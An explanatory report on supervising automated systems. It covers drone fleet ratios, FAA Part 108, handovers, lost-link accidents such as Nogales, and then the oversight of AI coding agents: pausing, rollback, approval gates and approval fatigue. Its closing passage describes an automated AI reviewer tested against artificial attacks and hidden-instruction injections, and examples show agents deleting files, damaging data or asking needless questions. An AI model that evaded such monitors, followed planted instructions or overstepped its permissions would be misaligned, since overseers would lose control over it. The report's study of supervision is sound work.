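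The team ran 8,875 trials of deliveries in which nothing went wrong, testing 355 combinations of conditions 25 times each. Changing the supervisor's shift pattern had no significant effect on workload. Changing the task had significant effects, but most were small or close to zero. The largest usually came from changing the maximum number of drones and the number launched at the same time.

These results do not show that one person can safely supervise 100 drones. The effects were small partly because of the assumption that each extra drone adds less work than the one before. The trials also covered only the flights to and from the customer, not the delivery itself, and a supervisor's workload on an uneventful flight is weak evidence of how they would cope with an emergency.

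The original plan included simulator trials with people, but a September 2021 revision removed them and expanded the modelling. ASSURE presents the models as a way to decide which human trials to run. It says the FAA needs answers to further questions before it can write substantial rules for one person supervising several drones.

### Several supervisors sharing many aircraft

A company can let a group of supervisors share a fleet of drones instead of giving each supervisor a fixed set. NASA calls this m:N operation, where m is the number of pilots and N is the number of aircraft. The main advantage is that any supervisor who is free can help a drone that needs it.

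In the earlier queueing model, a drone waits 32 seconds on average when two supervisors each handle seven drones. If they share all 14, the average wait falls to 22 seconds, because one supervisor is no longer idle while the other has a queue.

However, a supervisor who helps an unfamiliar drone must first find out what it is doing. If this lengthens every intervention from 20 to 30 seconds, the average wait in the shared arrangement rises to 65 seconds, twice as long as with separate fleets. Sharing therefore works best when the drones and their missions are similar, or when the display makes a drone's situation clear at a glance.

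Sakakeeny and colleagues propose dividing work between people and automation task by task. Their framework splits each task into four steps, much like the stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Each step can go to a pilot, an air traffic controller, the aircraft or software on the ground.

The best choice can change during a flight. When keeping aircraft apart, it depends on how soon they might come too close, how many aircraft each pilot has, and whether the command link is working. For example, a pilot with one aircraft and several minutes' warning could plan a new route, while a pilot with 20 aircraft and a few seconds' warning would have to leave the manoeuvre to software. The framework is conceptual and doesn't establish how many aircraft a group of pilots could handle.

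### What Part 108 would require

US rules for small drones prohibit one person from operating several at once without special permission from the FAA. The proposed Part 108 would replace many of these individual permissions with a general system for flights beyond visual line of sight.

The proposal includes two types of approval. A permit would cover lower-risk operations, with limits on the weight of the drones, the size of the fleet and the population density of the area they fly over. A company that wanted to exceed those limits would usually need an operating certificate, which involves a more thorough review and a formal system for managing safety.

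DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the proposed limits for permits. A delivery company could have up to 100 active drones weighing up to 55 pounds each, and a surveying company could have up to 25 weighing up to 110 pounds each. The law firm Pillsbury explains that these limits apply to the company. They are not supervision ratios, so a delivery company with 100 drones could employ one flight coordinator or 50 and still comply.

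According to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), a company must not assign a flight coordinator, the supervisor under Part 108, more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. There is no numerical limit, and the FAA would evaluate case by case any proposal to fly several drones.

This is a sensible approach because fan-out varies with the aircraft and the task, but it relies heavily on the quality of the company's evidence. If each intervention took 20 seconds and the FAA wanted coordinators to be busy for no more than 70 per cent of the time, a coordinator could help each drone about once every nine and a half minutes with 20 drones, or once every 48 minutes with 100. No delivery in ASSURE's model takes longer than 20 minutes, so with 100 drones at least half of the flights would have to finish without any help.

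A company might meet that standard on ordinary days and still fail in an emergency. The words "emergency conditions" should therefore require the company to show what happens when many drones need help at the same time, not only how busy its coordinators are on average.

Neither the coordinator nor the operations supervisor would need a pilot certificate. The FAA reasons that certification is "not consistent with the envisioned UAS and operation" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). It expects Part 108 drones to fly with little human involvement, whereas the pilot of a crewed aircraft controls the flight from the cockpit.

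Other requirements would replace the licence. The company would have to train its staff and authorise only qualified people to direct flights, and a certificate holder would need an FAA-accepted training programme. The Transportation Security Administration would check the backgrounds of coordinators and operations supervisors.

A conventional pilot's licence would be weak evidence that someone could supervise 20 drones, because it tests different skills. Company training could be more relevant if it included practice with several simultaneous failures. But without a common examination, the FAA would have to rely more on each company to judge whether its coordinators were competent.

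Software would do much of the work of avoiding collisions. Drones would detect other aircraft that broadcast their position and give way to them. Companies could also use automated data services to keep drones away from each other and from crewed aircraft. A reliable service increases fan-out by lengthening neglect time, because coordinators rarely need to intervene. However, an outage could affect every drone that depends on the service. The FAA would require companies to report such failures.

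Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position are harder to avoid. The proposal would require them to give way to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions that include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later identified gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. A coordinator could do little to fill such gaps, because someone watching 20 drones on a map can't steer one away from an aircraft the map doesn't show.

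The FAA missed the deadline for the final rule, which under an executive order fell on 2 April 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the rule on 10 July to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the White House that reviews federal regulations. The office still had the rule in early December. The text was not public in July, so the final requirements for coordinators and fleet sizes may differ from the proposal.

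### Running several AI agents at once

People who use AI agents face a similar calculation. Park and colleagues observed some developers briefing other agents while they waited for the first to finish. For a coding agent, neglect time is how long it works acceptably on its own, and interaction time is how long the developer takes to answer its questions or review its work.

Suppose an agent works for 25 minutes and its changes take five minutes to review. Fan-out is 25 ÷ 5 + 1 = 6, or four if the developer should be busy at most 70 per cent of the time. If the developer also needs five minutes to recall each task, every interaction takes ten minutes and fan-out falls to 3.5. These numbers are illustrative, and a software team would have to measure its own.

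Unlike an aircraft, a coding agent that has finished a draft can usually wait for hours without doing any harm, so the developer can review drafts one at a time. But if agents start new tasks in the meantime, unreviewed work can build up. Six agents that each finish a change every 25 minutes produce about 14 changes an hour, while a developer who spends ten minutes on each can review only six. After five hours, 42 changes are waiting, which would take another seven hours to review. The developer then has to work late, leave changes unused or review them less carefully.

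A team can prevent this backlog by making each agent wait for review before it starts something new. The six agents then complete at most six changes an hour, because that is all the developer can review. Four agents could produce the same amount, so the other two raise the cost without increasing output.

Neglect time is also harder to measure for agents. If an agent misunderstands its goal after two minutes and works for another 23 before it stops, its work was acceptable for only two of the 25 minutes it ran unattended. The other 23 minutes are like the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell attributed to lost situation awareness, except that the agent is producing work that somebody may have to undo. Measuring only how long agents run without asking for help therefore exaggerates how many a person can supervise.

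More capable agents don't necessarily increase fan-out, either. If an agent can work four times as long without help but its changes take four times as long to review, the ratio of neglect time to interaction time stays the same. Faster reviews would help more. In the example with ten-minute reviews, automatic tests that cut the developer's review time to four minutes would raise fan-out from 3.5 to just over 7, as long as the tests caught the mistakes the developer would have found.

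The distinction between loosely and tightly coupled work also applies well to AI agents. Agents fixing unrelated faults in separate projects are loosely coupled, like delivery drones. Agents changing the same program are more like the drones on the ridge, because one agent's change can break another's. The developer has to check how the changes work together as well as each one alone. With four agents there are six pairs of changes that might conflict, and with eight there are 28, so the checking can grow much faster than the number of agents.

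Several agents that use the same model and read the same instruction file may misinterpret an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so comparing their work would not reveal the mistake. One precaution is to run a single agent to completion and check its interpretation before starting the others.

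## Returning control to a human, and flying on when the link is lost

Supervisors sometimes have to take control back from a machine, usually because its automation can't handle the situation. A *handover* is a transfer of control between a machine and a human, or between two humans. It takes time that a moving aircraft may not have and requires a working connection.

### The steps of a handover

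Suppose a delivery drone is flying at 20 metres a second when its software detects an obstacle it can't steer around. With illustrative timings, the handover might run as follows:

| Step | What happens | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The software recognises the problem | 2 s | 40 m |
| Alert | The supervisor notices the alarm and selects the right drone | 3 s | 60 m |
| Regain the picture | The supervisor works out where the drone is and what is near it | 10 s | 200 m |
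| Decide | The supervisor chooses a response | 4 s | 80 m |
| Act | The supervisor enters a command and the drone starts to obey | 3 s | 60 m |
| Confirm | The supervisor checks that the drone has accepted the command and that nobody else is controlling it | 2 s | 40 m |

The handover takes 24 seconds, during which the drone flies 480 metres. If the obstacle is a crane 300 metres ahead, the drone reaches it in 15 seconds, just as the supervisor finishes working out what is happening. The drone may also have to wait for a busy supervisor, and the average wait of 32 seconds in the earlier example with seven drones would add another 640 metres.

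Faster reactions would help only a little, because working out what is happening takes the longest, and a supervisor who has lost situation awareness may need far more than ten seconds. It is better for the drone to stop before it alerts the supervisor. A drone that can hover stops after 140 metres in total if it brakes as soon as it has detected the crane, slowing by 2 metres per second every second. The supervisor can then take as long as the battery allows. A fixed-wing drone would have to turn away or circle.

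### How quickly people take over

Much of the research on takeover times involves automated cars. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from about 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been using a handheld device.

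Drivers can take much longer to resume control when they don't have to hurry. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control without time pressure. A car moving at 20 metres a second would travel between 38 and 514 metres in that time. A designer who planned for the average person would leave many others too little time.

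A drone supervisor will often need longer to take control than a driver, who is already in the vehicle, can see the road and has a steering wheel. The supervisor may have to find the right drone among several, read its situation from a map and type a command.

Accident recordings give some idea of the delays. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* into the loss of an MQ-9 drone in 2017 describes a crew whose screens failed on final approach because another drone's transmitter interfered with the signal. Twenty-one seconds later, a crew member asked other crews by radio to reduce power, and the first reply came 50 seconds after the failure. A delivery drone flying at 20 metres a second would have travelled a kilometre by then.

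Response time is also a poor measure of how well a takeover goes. In *"Take Over!"*, a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had five seconds' warning acted sooner than drivers who had seven, but their takeovers were generally worse. A driver who swerves straight into the next lane responds faster than one who checks the mirror first. A useful test also measures whether people understood the situation, chose a suitable action and kept a safe distance.

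Sometimes no human could take over quickly enough. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Near-Term Human-Systems Integration Challenges with UAS Automation* (2018), Ellen Bass recalled a contentious discussion about whether every drone should be able to land automatically. Some pilots took pride in landing the aircraft themselves. Bass asked what would happen if a gust struck and the link failed in the last 50 feet. A drone descending at 3 metres a second covers that distance in about five seconds, so the case for automatic landing is strong wherever a failed landing could hurt someone.

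### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a drone crashed in Arizona after its pilot moved control from one console to another. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes the crash in detail.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used the aircraft, a Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan, to patrol the Mexican border. General Atomics built and maintained the aircraft and supplied its pilots. The ground station at Sierra Vista had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second.

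Both consoles had a "condition lever", but its function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the flying console, the forward position supplied fuel to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever controlled the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle, which locked the iris. If the camera console took over flying with its lever still in the middle, it would cut off the engine's fuel.

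The consoles' screens had a history of freezing. A log listed 16 of these lock-ups since December 2005, including two just before this flight. A technician responded by swapping the main processor cards between the two consoles. Everything then seemed to work, and the aircraft took off at 6.51 pm, almost two hours late.

The accident pilot began a second turn at the controls at 3 am. Soon afterwards, the lower screen on the first console went blank, then returned with frozen data. The pilot told the Border Patrol agent that they needed to switch positions, and the agent left the ground station. At some point the pilot also telephoned an instructor in a building across the ramp.

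The checklist for switching consoles had five items. The pilot reported checking the first two, which concerned the stability system and the ignition. The third was to match the second console's condition lever to the first console's. The pilot, who was "in a hurry" and not using the checklist, did not match them. The procedure also called for a second person to help with the checklist, but the technician who was there did not take on that role.

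Control passed to the second console at 3:32:57. The recorded data showed its lever in the stop position one second later, and at 3:33:01 an engine-failure warning appeared on a lower display. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The system used the same warning tone for every fault, and the technician thought the tone meant the satellite link had failed. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the display did not rank its warnings by urgency, and the main flight display on the second console was probably blank.

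The pilot concluded that the second console had locked up too, but recorded data later showed that it hadn't. The NTSB found that a quick diagnosis should have allowed the pilot to restart the engine. Instead, the crew switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would follow its automatic lost-link procedure. The ground station lost all data at 3:35:03, two minutes after the engine warning.

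The procedure required the aircraft to climb, which it could not do without an engine. The instructor arrived soon after and noticed that the levers were in the wrong position, but by then the aircraft had sunk too low for the radio signal to reach it. It crashed at about 3.50 am within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

The pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. According to the training records, the pilot had not completed the modules on handover procedures. CBP had verbally approved the pilot to fly, but only with an instructor in the ground station.

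The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. It listed three contributing factors: the unresolved lock-ups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's inadequate oversight. The board's synopsis of the case, *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), lists 17 recommendations to CBP and five to the FAA, including clearer warnings, a readily available backup pilot and a requirement to handle drone emergencies like those of crewed aircraft.

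The design deserves more blame than the wording of the probable cause suggests. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew had accidentally shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft while switching positions, though they restarted it. A checklist works only if a worried person remembers to use it. After the Nogales crash, designers proposed blocking the transfer whenever the levers were in different positions, which would work even if the pilot was in a hurry. Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, also identified many underlying errors that the NTSB had not addressed.

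### What an aircraft does when the link fails

The FAA calls the part of a command link that carries commands to the aircraft the *uplink*, and the part that returns the aircraft's status the *downlink*. A supervisor who loses the uplink may still be able to watch the aircraft but can't command it, while one who loses the downlink can send commands but can't see their effect.

A partial failure can be more confusing than a complete one. In another U.S. Air Force accident, a crew took over an MQ-1B drone with a suspected engine problem. The downlink deteriorated during the descent. The crew received repeated stall warnings, but their displays had become too unreliable to guide their commands.

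Any remotely piloted aircraft is temporarily unsupervised when its uplink fails, whatever its autonomy level. Even a person who normally approves every action can no longer approve or veto any. As Sakakeeny and colleagues note, the aircraft must then be able to fly safely by itself. Aviation rules have not always reflected this. According to Shively, ICAO's manual on remotely piloted aircraft excluded "autonomous" operations. Its definition of the term included lost-link flight, because no pilot can intervene after the link is lost, yet the manual discussed such flight in six chapters.

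Designers have to choose in advance what the aircraft will do. Each common choice can be dangerous in the wrong place:

| Default | Main advantage | Where it can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | Gives a brief fault time to clear | Near other traffic, or with little battery left |
| Climb | May restore the radio signal and clears obstacles | Beneath crewed aircraft |
| Return to base | Brings the aircraft to a known landing place | Where a building or bad weather lies on the way |
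| Land immediately | Ends the flight while the aircraft still has power | Over a road, a crowd or water |
| End the flight, for example by cutting the motors | Stops the aircraft from leaving its permitted area | Over people |

The order of these actions also matters. Suppose a drone has nine minutes of battery left and is 4 kilometres from base. It flies at 20 metres a second through the air, but a headwind of 10 metres a second halves its speed over the ground. Returning takes 400 seconds, within the 540 available. If the drone first hovers for three minutes to try to regain the link, it needs 580 seconds and comes down about 400 metres short.

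The plan at Nogales shows how a lost-link setting can become unsafe as the aircraft moves. Before take-off, another pilot had set the lost-link altitude to 9,000 feet, but the airspace reserved for the drone during the patrol extended from 14,000 to 16,000 feet. Even with a working engine, the drone could have descended 5,000 feet below that airspace. The NTSB found that a pilot had not raised the setting after leaving the take-off area and did not understand the consequences of leaving it unchanged.

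The Nogales plan was also unsafe if the link never returned, because the aircraft would follow its route until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along it. A contractor had chosen the waypoints using a satellite-image website, where some pictures were one to three years old. CBP checked the waypoints on the same website, and neither used another method to make sure the waypoints weren't over populated areas. The NTSB recommended that CBP plan a route to a safe place for a crash landing.

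### Who has to know the plan

Like the supervisor, air traffic controllers need to know where an aircraft will go, because they have to keep other aircraft out of its way. CBP's permission to fly required the Nogales pilot to tell controllers immediately about the aircraft's last position, its remaining fuel and its lost-link route. The pilot reported the lost link but did not discuss a specific route. CBP had also changed some of its lost-link routes without telling controllers. While the aircraft was gliding towards the ground, controllers expected it to fly its usual course at 15,000 feet.

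A transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar, can automatically warn controllers that the link is lost. The US has used code 7400 for this since 2016. The guidance in the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) became part of the standing order for controllers the following year. Flightradar24 reports that the UK has also adopted the code, but that ICAO has not yet recognised it. The code does not indicate the planned route, and it would not have helped for long at Nogales, where the aircraft switched off its transponder to save battery power after the engine stopped.

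Shared procedures can fill some of the gap. *DO-400*, from the standards body RTCA, sets out procedures for civilian drones that lose their command link. According to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*, these are comparable to the procedures for crewed aircraft that lose radio contact, but they become official guidance only if the FAA adopts them. Pillsbury notes that the proposed Part 108 would require companies to have lost-link procedures.

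The 2017 MQ-9 accident shows why a crew taking over an aircraft must replace the previous crew's lost-link plan. One crew flew the mission by satellite, then handed the aircraft to another crew to land by a direct radio link. The new pilot tried to send a new lost-link plan and announced that it had been sent. The only way to check was a brief message on one display, which the pilot reported seeing, but the investigation concluded that the transfer had failed. The pilot later changed the plan on the ground computer, but investigators found no evidence that the changes reached the aircraft.

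About 20 minutes after the handover, interference cut the downlink. The aircraft would follow its plan only if it also lost the uplink, so the crew switched the uplink off, as their emergency procedure required. The aircraft then followed the previous crew's plan and turned away from the airfield. That crew had not deleted the waypoints the aircraft had already passed, and these led far back into the mission area. The plan also disabled the aircraft's direct downlink for the first part of the route.

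The crew that had sent the old plan was no longer available, so a different crew prepared to regain control by satellite. They gave up when they learned that the landing crew had switched off the aircraft's satellite equipment after the handover. Landing crews often did this to get ahead on their checklists. The aircraft, worth $10.3 million, ran out of fuel two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed.

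At Nogales and in 2017, the crews deliberately cut the link because they believed the aircraft would fly safely without it. Both crews would have benefited from a display showing the plan stored on the aircraft, rather than the one on the ground, and whether the aircraft could still carry it out. The confirmation step of a handover should therefore cover the fallback plan as well as the controls.

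### When no human can take over

Some systems are designed to operate without a human fallback. Sakakeeny and colleagues distinguish "automated control", in which the machine calls a human if its measured performance falls below a set level, from "fully automated control", in which it never needs one. In the FAA's "autonomous" category, the pilot can't do the task, so the machine has to detect its own limits and reach a safe state.

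Some limits, such as a lost link, are easy to detect, because a drone can start a timer whenever messages from the ground stop. The designer still has to choose how long the drone waits before responding. At 20 metres a second, a drone with a five-second timer flies 100 metres before it responds, while a half-second timer might trigger the fallback at every brief interruption.

An error in the drone's own measurements is harder to find. If its satellite receiver reports a position 50 metres off, the autopilot can hold that false position and show no error. The drone needs an independent measurement, such as a camera view of known landmarks, to detect the mistake.

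Too much caution is also risky. If a company makes 1,000 deliveries a day and its drones wrongly detect a fault on 1 per cent of them, it will have ten unnecessary emergency landings a day. The designer has to weigh the danger of those landings against the danger of flying on with a real fault.

The fallback must also work without the parts that have failed. The Predator B at Nogales had a backup satellite link and an automatic ignition system. When the engine stopped, the aircraft shut down the satellite system to save battery power, which also disabled the automatic ignition that might have restarted the engine. The NTSB recommended a way to restart the engine without the direct radio link, and enough electrical power for every system essential to control.

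Some failures may leave no plan that works, so designers also need to limit where an uncontrolled aircraft can go. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) treats this as a separate step, called containment. A drone might carry an independent device that cuts its motors before it can leave a sparsely populated area and reach a town. This would probably destroy the drone, but it could be the safest remaining option.

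AI agents that run overnight with nobody available need a fallback too. Because an agent may not recognise when a task is beyond it, the surrounding software should set limits. It could stop an agent that spends too much, runs too long or fails repeatedly, then save the work and withdraw the agent's access to live systems.

### Pausing an AI agent

When a supervisor pauses an agent, the surrounding software usually stops running new tool calls, but work the agent has already started may continue. A command may still be copying files, or a rented server may still be processing data and adding to the bill. A good pause control would therefore list everything still running and let the supervisor stop each item separately.

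Stopping halfway can also do harm. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 10,000 customer accounts to a new database and somebody stops it after 4,000. If the shop's website checks only one database, some customers can't log in. An agent that has turned off a security alarm for maintenance leaves the system exposed if it stops before turning the alarm back on. Some tasks have a stage, like the last part of a landing, when finishing is safer than stopping.

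A supervisor may therefore need two controls. One stops everything at once, for example when an agent is deleting the wrong files. The other lets the agent continue to a point where the system is in a consistent state before stopping, such as the end of the account transfer or the return of all 4,000 accounts. The designer has to define these stopping points before the task starts, because someone who has just pressed "stop" will have trouble working them out.

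An AI agent that loses contact with its supervisor faces the same issue as an aircraft that loses its link. If the agent asks for approval after the developer has closed the laptop, it can wait, continue, undo its work or stop. Waiting is a good default when the agent is writing a draft, but a bad one when it has taken a website offline and needs approval to restart it.

### Undoing what an agent has done

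A *checkpoint* is a saved state to which a system can return. Version control, which stores successive versions of files, lets a programmer easily restore a program after a bad edit. But a checkpoint can restore only what it recorded. When Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code in 2025, they could undo the agent's own file edits but not the effects of the commands it ran.

Restoring a checkpoint can also remove other people's work. Suppose an online shop saves its database at noon, an agent damages it at 12.10, and a developer notices at 12.40. If customers place three orders a minute, restoring the noon copy erases 120 orders along with the damage. The developer may have to repair the damaged records individually instead, or restore the copy and re-enter the missing orders.

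Other actions have no true reversal, and the most anyone can do is compensate for them:

| Action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read the original |
| Making a payment | Request a refund | The recipient may refuse or disappear |
| Publishing a password | Change the password | Somebody may already have used it |
| Deleting the only copy of a file | Recreate it from other sources | Some of the information is lost |

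Database researchers have long used compensation for tasks that are too long to treat as a single reversible operation. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing such a task into steps, each with a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't rent a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller might still have to pay a cancellation fee, so it makes sense to put the steps that are hardest to reverse last, after the agent has checked that everything else is possible.

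### Resuming a half-finished task

A person who takes over from an agent has to regain the picture, just as a drone supervisor does. Reading a full log can be slow. At ten seconds an entry, 200 actions take 33 minutes to read. A summary is quicker but may leave out the mistake that caused the trouble, especially if the same model wrote it. A useful record combines a short summary with links to the evidence, and should include:

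- the original goal and any limits the user set;
- the steps the agent completed, with the results of any checks;
- the step in progress and anything still running;
- temporary changes that somebody needs to reverse, such as a disabled alarm;
- the assumptions the agent made and the work that remains.

The last action before an interruption is often the hardest to record. If an agent sends a payment request and the connection fails before a reply arrives, the payment may or may not have gone through. Similarly, when an aircraft's downlink is lost, a command may have reached the aircraft even though nobody can see its effect. Sending the payment request again could pay the bill twice, so the person or agent who resumes the task should first check with the payment service. Many services also accept a unique reference number with each request, which lets them recognise and reject a duplicate.

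The same problem can affect a whole batch. If an agent stops after paying 600 of 1,000 employees and then restarts from the beginning, it pays 600 people twice. To avoid this, it must save a record of each payment as it is completed, rather than at the end.

Circumstances can also change during a pause. A colleague may have edited the same files, a price may have risen, or the user may no longer want the work. An agent that resumes on Monday with Friday's plan can fail as the MQ-9 did, by following old instructions from a new starting point. Before acting again, the agent should compare its saved record with the current state of the files and systems, and ask the user about any difference that affects the goal.

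## Approving and interrupting an AI agent's actions

An approval gate prevents an agent from acting until a person agrees, whereas checkpoints and stop controls apply after it has begun acting. Approval gates are the most direct way to keep a human in the loop, but they offer no protection if the person doesn't read what they are approving.

### How an approval gate works

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free some disk space on a server. The gate works as follows:

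1. The agent's model proposes an action, such as a command to delete a folder of old log files.
2. The surrounding software compares the action with the permissions the user has already given.
3. If none of them covers it, the software pauses the agent and shows the user the command in a prompt.
4. The user allows the action once, allows all similar actions from then on, or refuses.
5. The software runs the command or tells the model about the refusal, and the agent continues from there.

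An agent that waits for approval before acting is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so nothing happens if nobody answers. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) also counts pauses for clarification as human checkpoints. A question such as "is anyone still using this folder?" may prevent more harm than a request for permission to delete it.

The developer has to check both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes while producing it. Reviewing the code later won't reveal that the agent deleted the only copy of the logs or read a file of passwords. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that care with code did not carry over to actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared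 with 67 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions between people and agents, from two sources. Claude Code records covered whole sessions, so the researchers could see how long the agent worked and when users stepped in. Records from the company's public interface, which other businesses use to build their own agents, covered more kinds of work but only as separate tool calls. Claude classified the data because privacy limits prevented the researchers from reading it themselves.

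The study divided Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the user interrupts it.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Longest runs (99.9th percentile of turns) | Under 25 minutes in October 2025 | Over 45 minutes in January 2026 |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% for users with about 750 sessions |
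| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% for users with around 10 sessions | About 9% for more experienced users |

The longest runs, those above the 99.9th percentile, make up only one turn in 1,000. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed. Until mid-January, the longest runs got steadily longer, without jumping at each new model, so Anthropic thought that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks had probably contributed. After that, the longest runs became somewhat shorter while the number of users was doubling.

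On the public interface, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. About 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 of the nearly one million calls in the sample.

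The study covers one company's models over a few months, and nearly half of the tool calls on the public interface were for software engineering. People may supervise agents differently in fields such as law or medicine, where the work is harder to check.

### Why auto-approval and interruptions can both rise

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom and also interrupted it more. These findings are compatible because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop a bad action by refusing to approve it, so they have to interrupt the agent.

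Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 turns, and a new user and an experienced user each catch nine of the ten mistakes. The new user refuses four at approval prompts and interrupts the agent for the other five. The experienced user sees no approval prompts and interrupts the agent for all nine. The experienced user therefore interrupts almost twice as often, even though both catch the same number of mistakes.

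Anthropic interprets its figures as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but other explanations also fit. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some newcomers may have approved every step only because they hadn't changed the settings. Experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction. People who stayed for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than people who gave up after ten.

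The interruption rate is also a poor measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run uninterrupted. The study did not measure how many turns were going wrong, so it cannot show whether users should have interrupted more.

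Wu and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether experienced users watch their agents. In their survey, 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and there was no sign that they compensated with other safeguards.

Agents can also stop themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments, and that some of its questions may have been unnecessary.

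### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. It is closer to complacency than to automation bias. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a user should refuse 30 of 1,000 requests. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97 per cent. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, only about one of the bad requests.

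Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, so people are evidently willing to refuse an agent. But they would probably reject plans more often than commands even if they read both with equal care, because a plan is a draft they expect to revise.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find permission prompts tiresome. About 62 per cent of users had either told Claude Code to stop asking about certain shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

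Researchers can measure what reviewers miss only if they know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic therefore paid a research firm to run an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the firm was evaluating them, but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

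Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Mackworth found a similar decline in people watching for rare signals.

Developers working on their own projects might do better, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose and some may have assumed that a command in a test environment could do no harm. The decline could also be partly misleading if the people who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

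Wu and colleagues independently support the general finding, although their respondents were volunteers describing their own habits. Of these respondents, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 per cent, and highest for connecting to the internet or outside tools, at 36 per cent.

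Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported no such knowledge. This doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without checking them closely. However, the gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents.

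### Automated review as the default

Anthropic responded by removing most of the prompts. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate AI model reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, except for users who had already chosen another default. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

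Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, also uses an automated reviewer. It reports that the reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of chats in this mode.

Anthropic said that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Its main results were:

| Measure | Manual approval | Auto mode |
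|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands caught in the experiment | 13.6% | 89% |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Artificial attacks missed in tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company | No figure | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |
| Successful attacks using hidden instructions, in tests by Trajectory Labs | No figure | 0 of 720 |

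The experiment is the clearest comparison because the testers and the automated reviewer judged the same commands. Those commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, so it is less clear how either would do on borderline cases.

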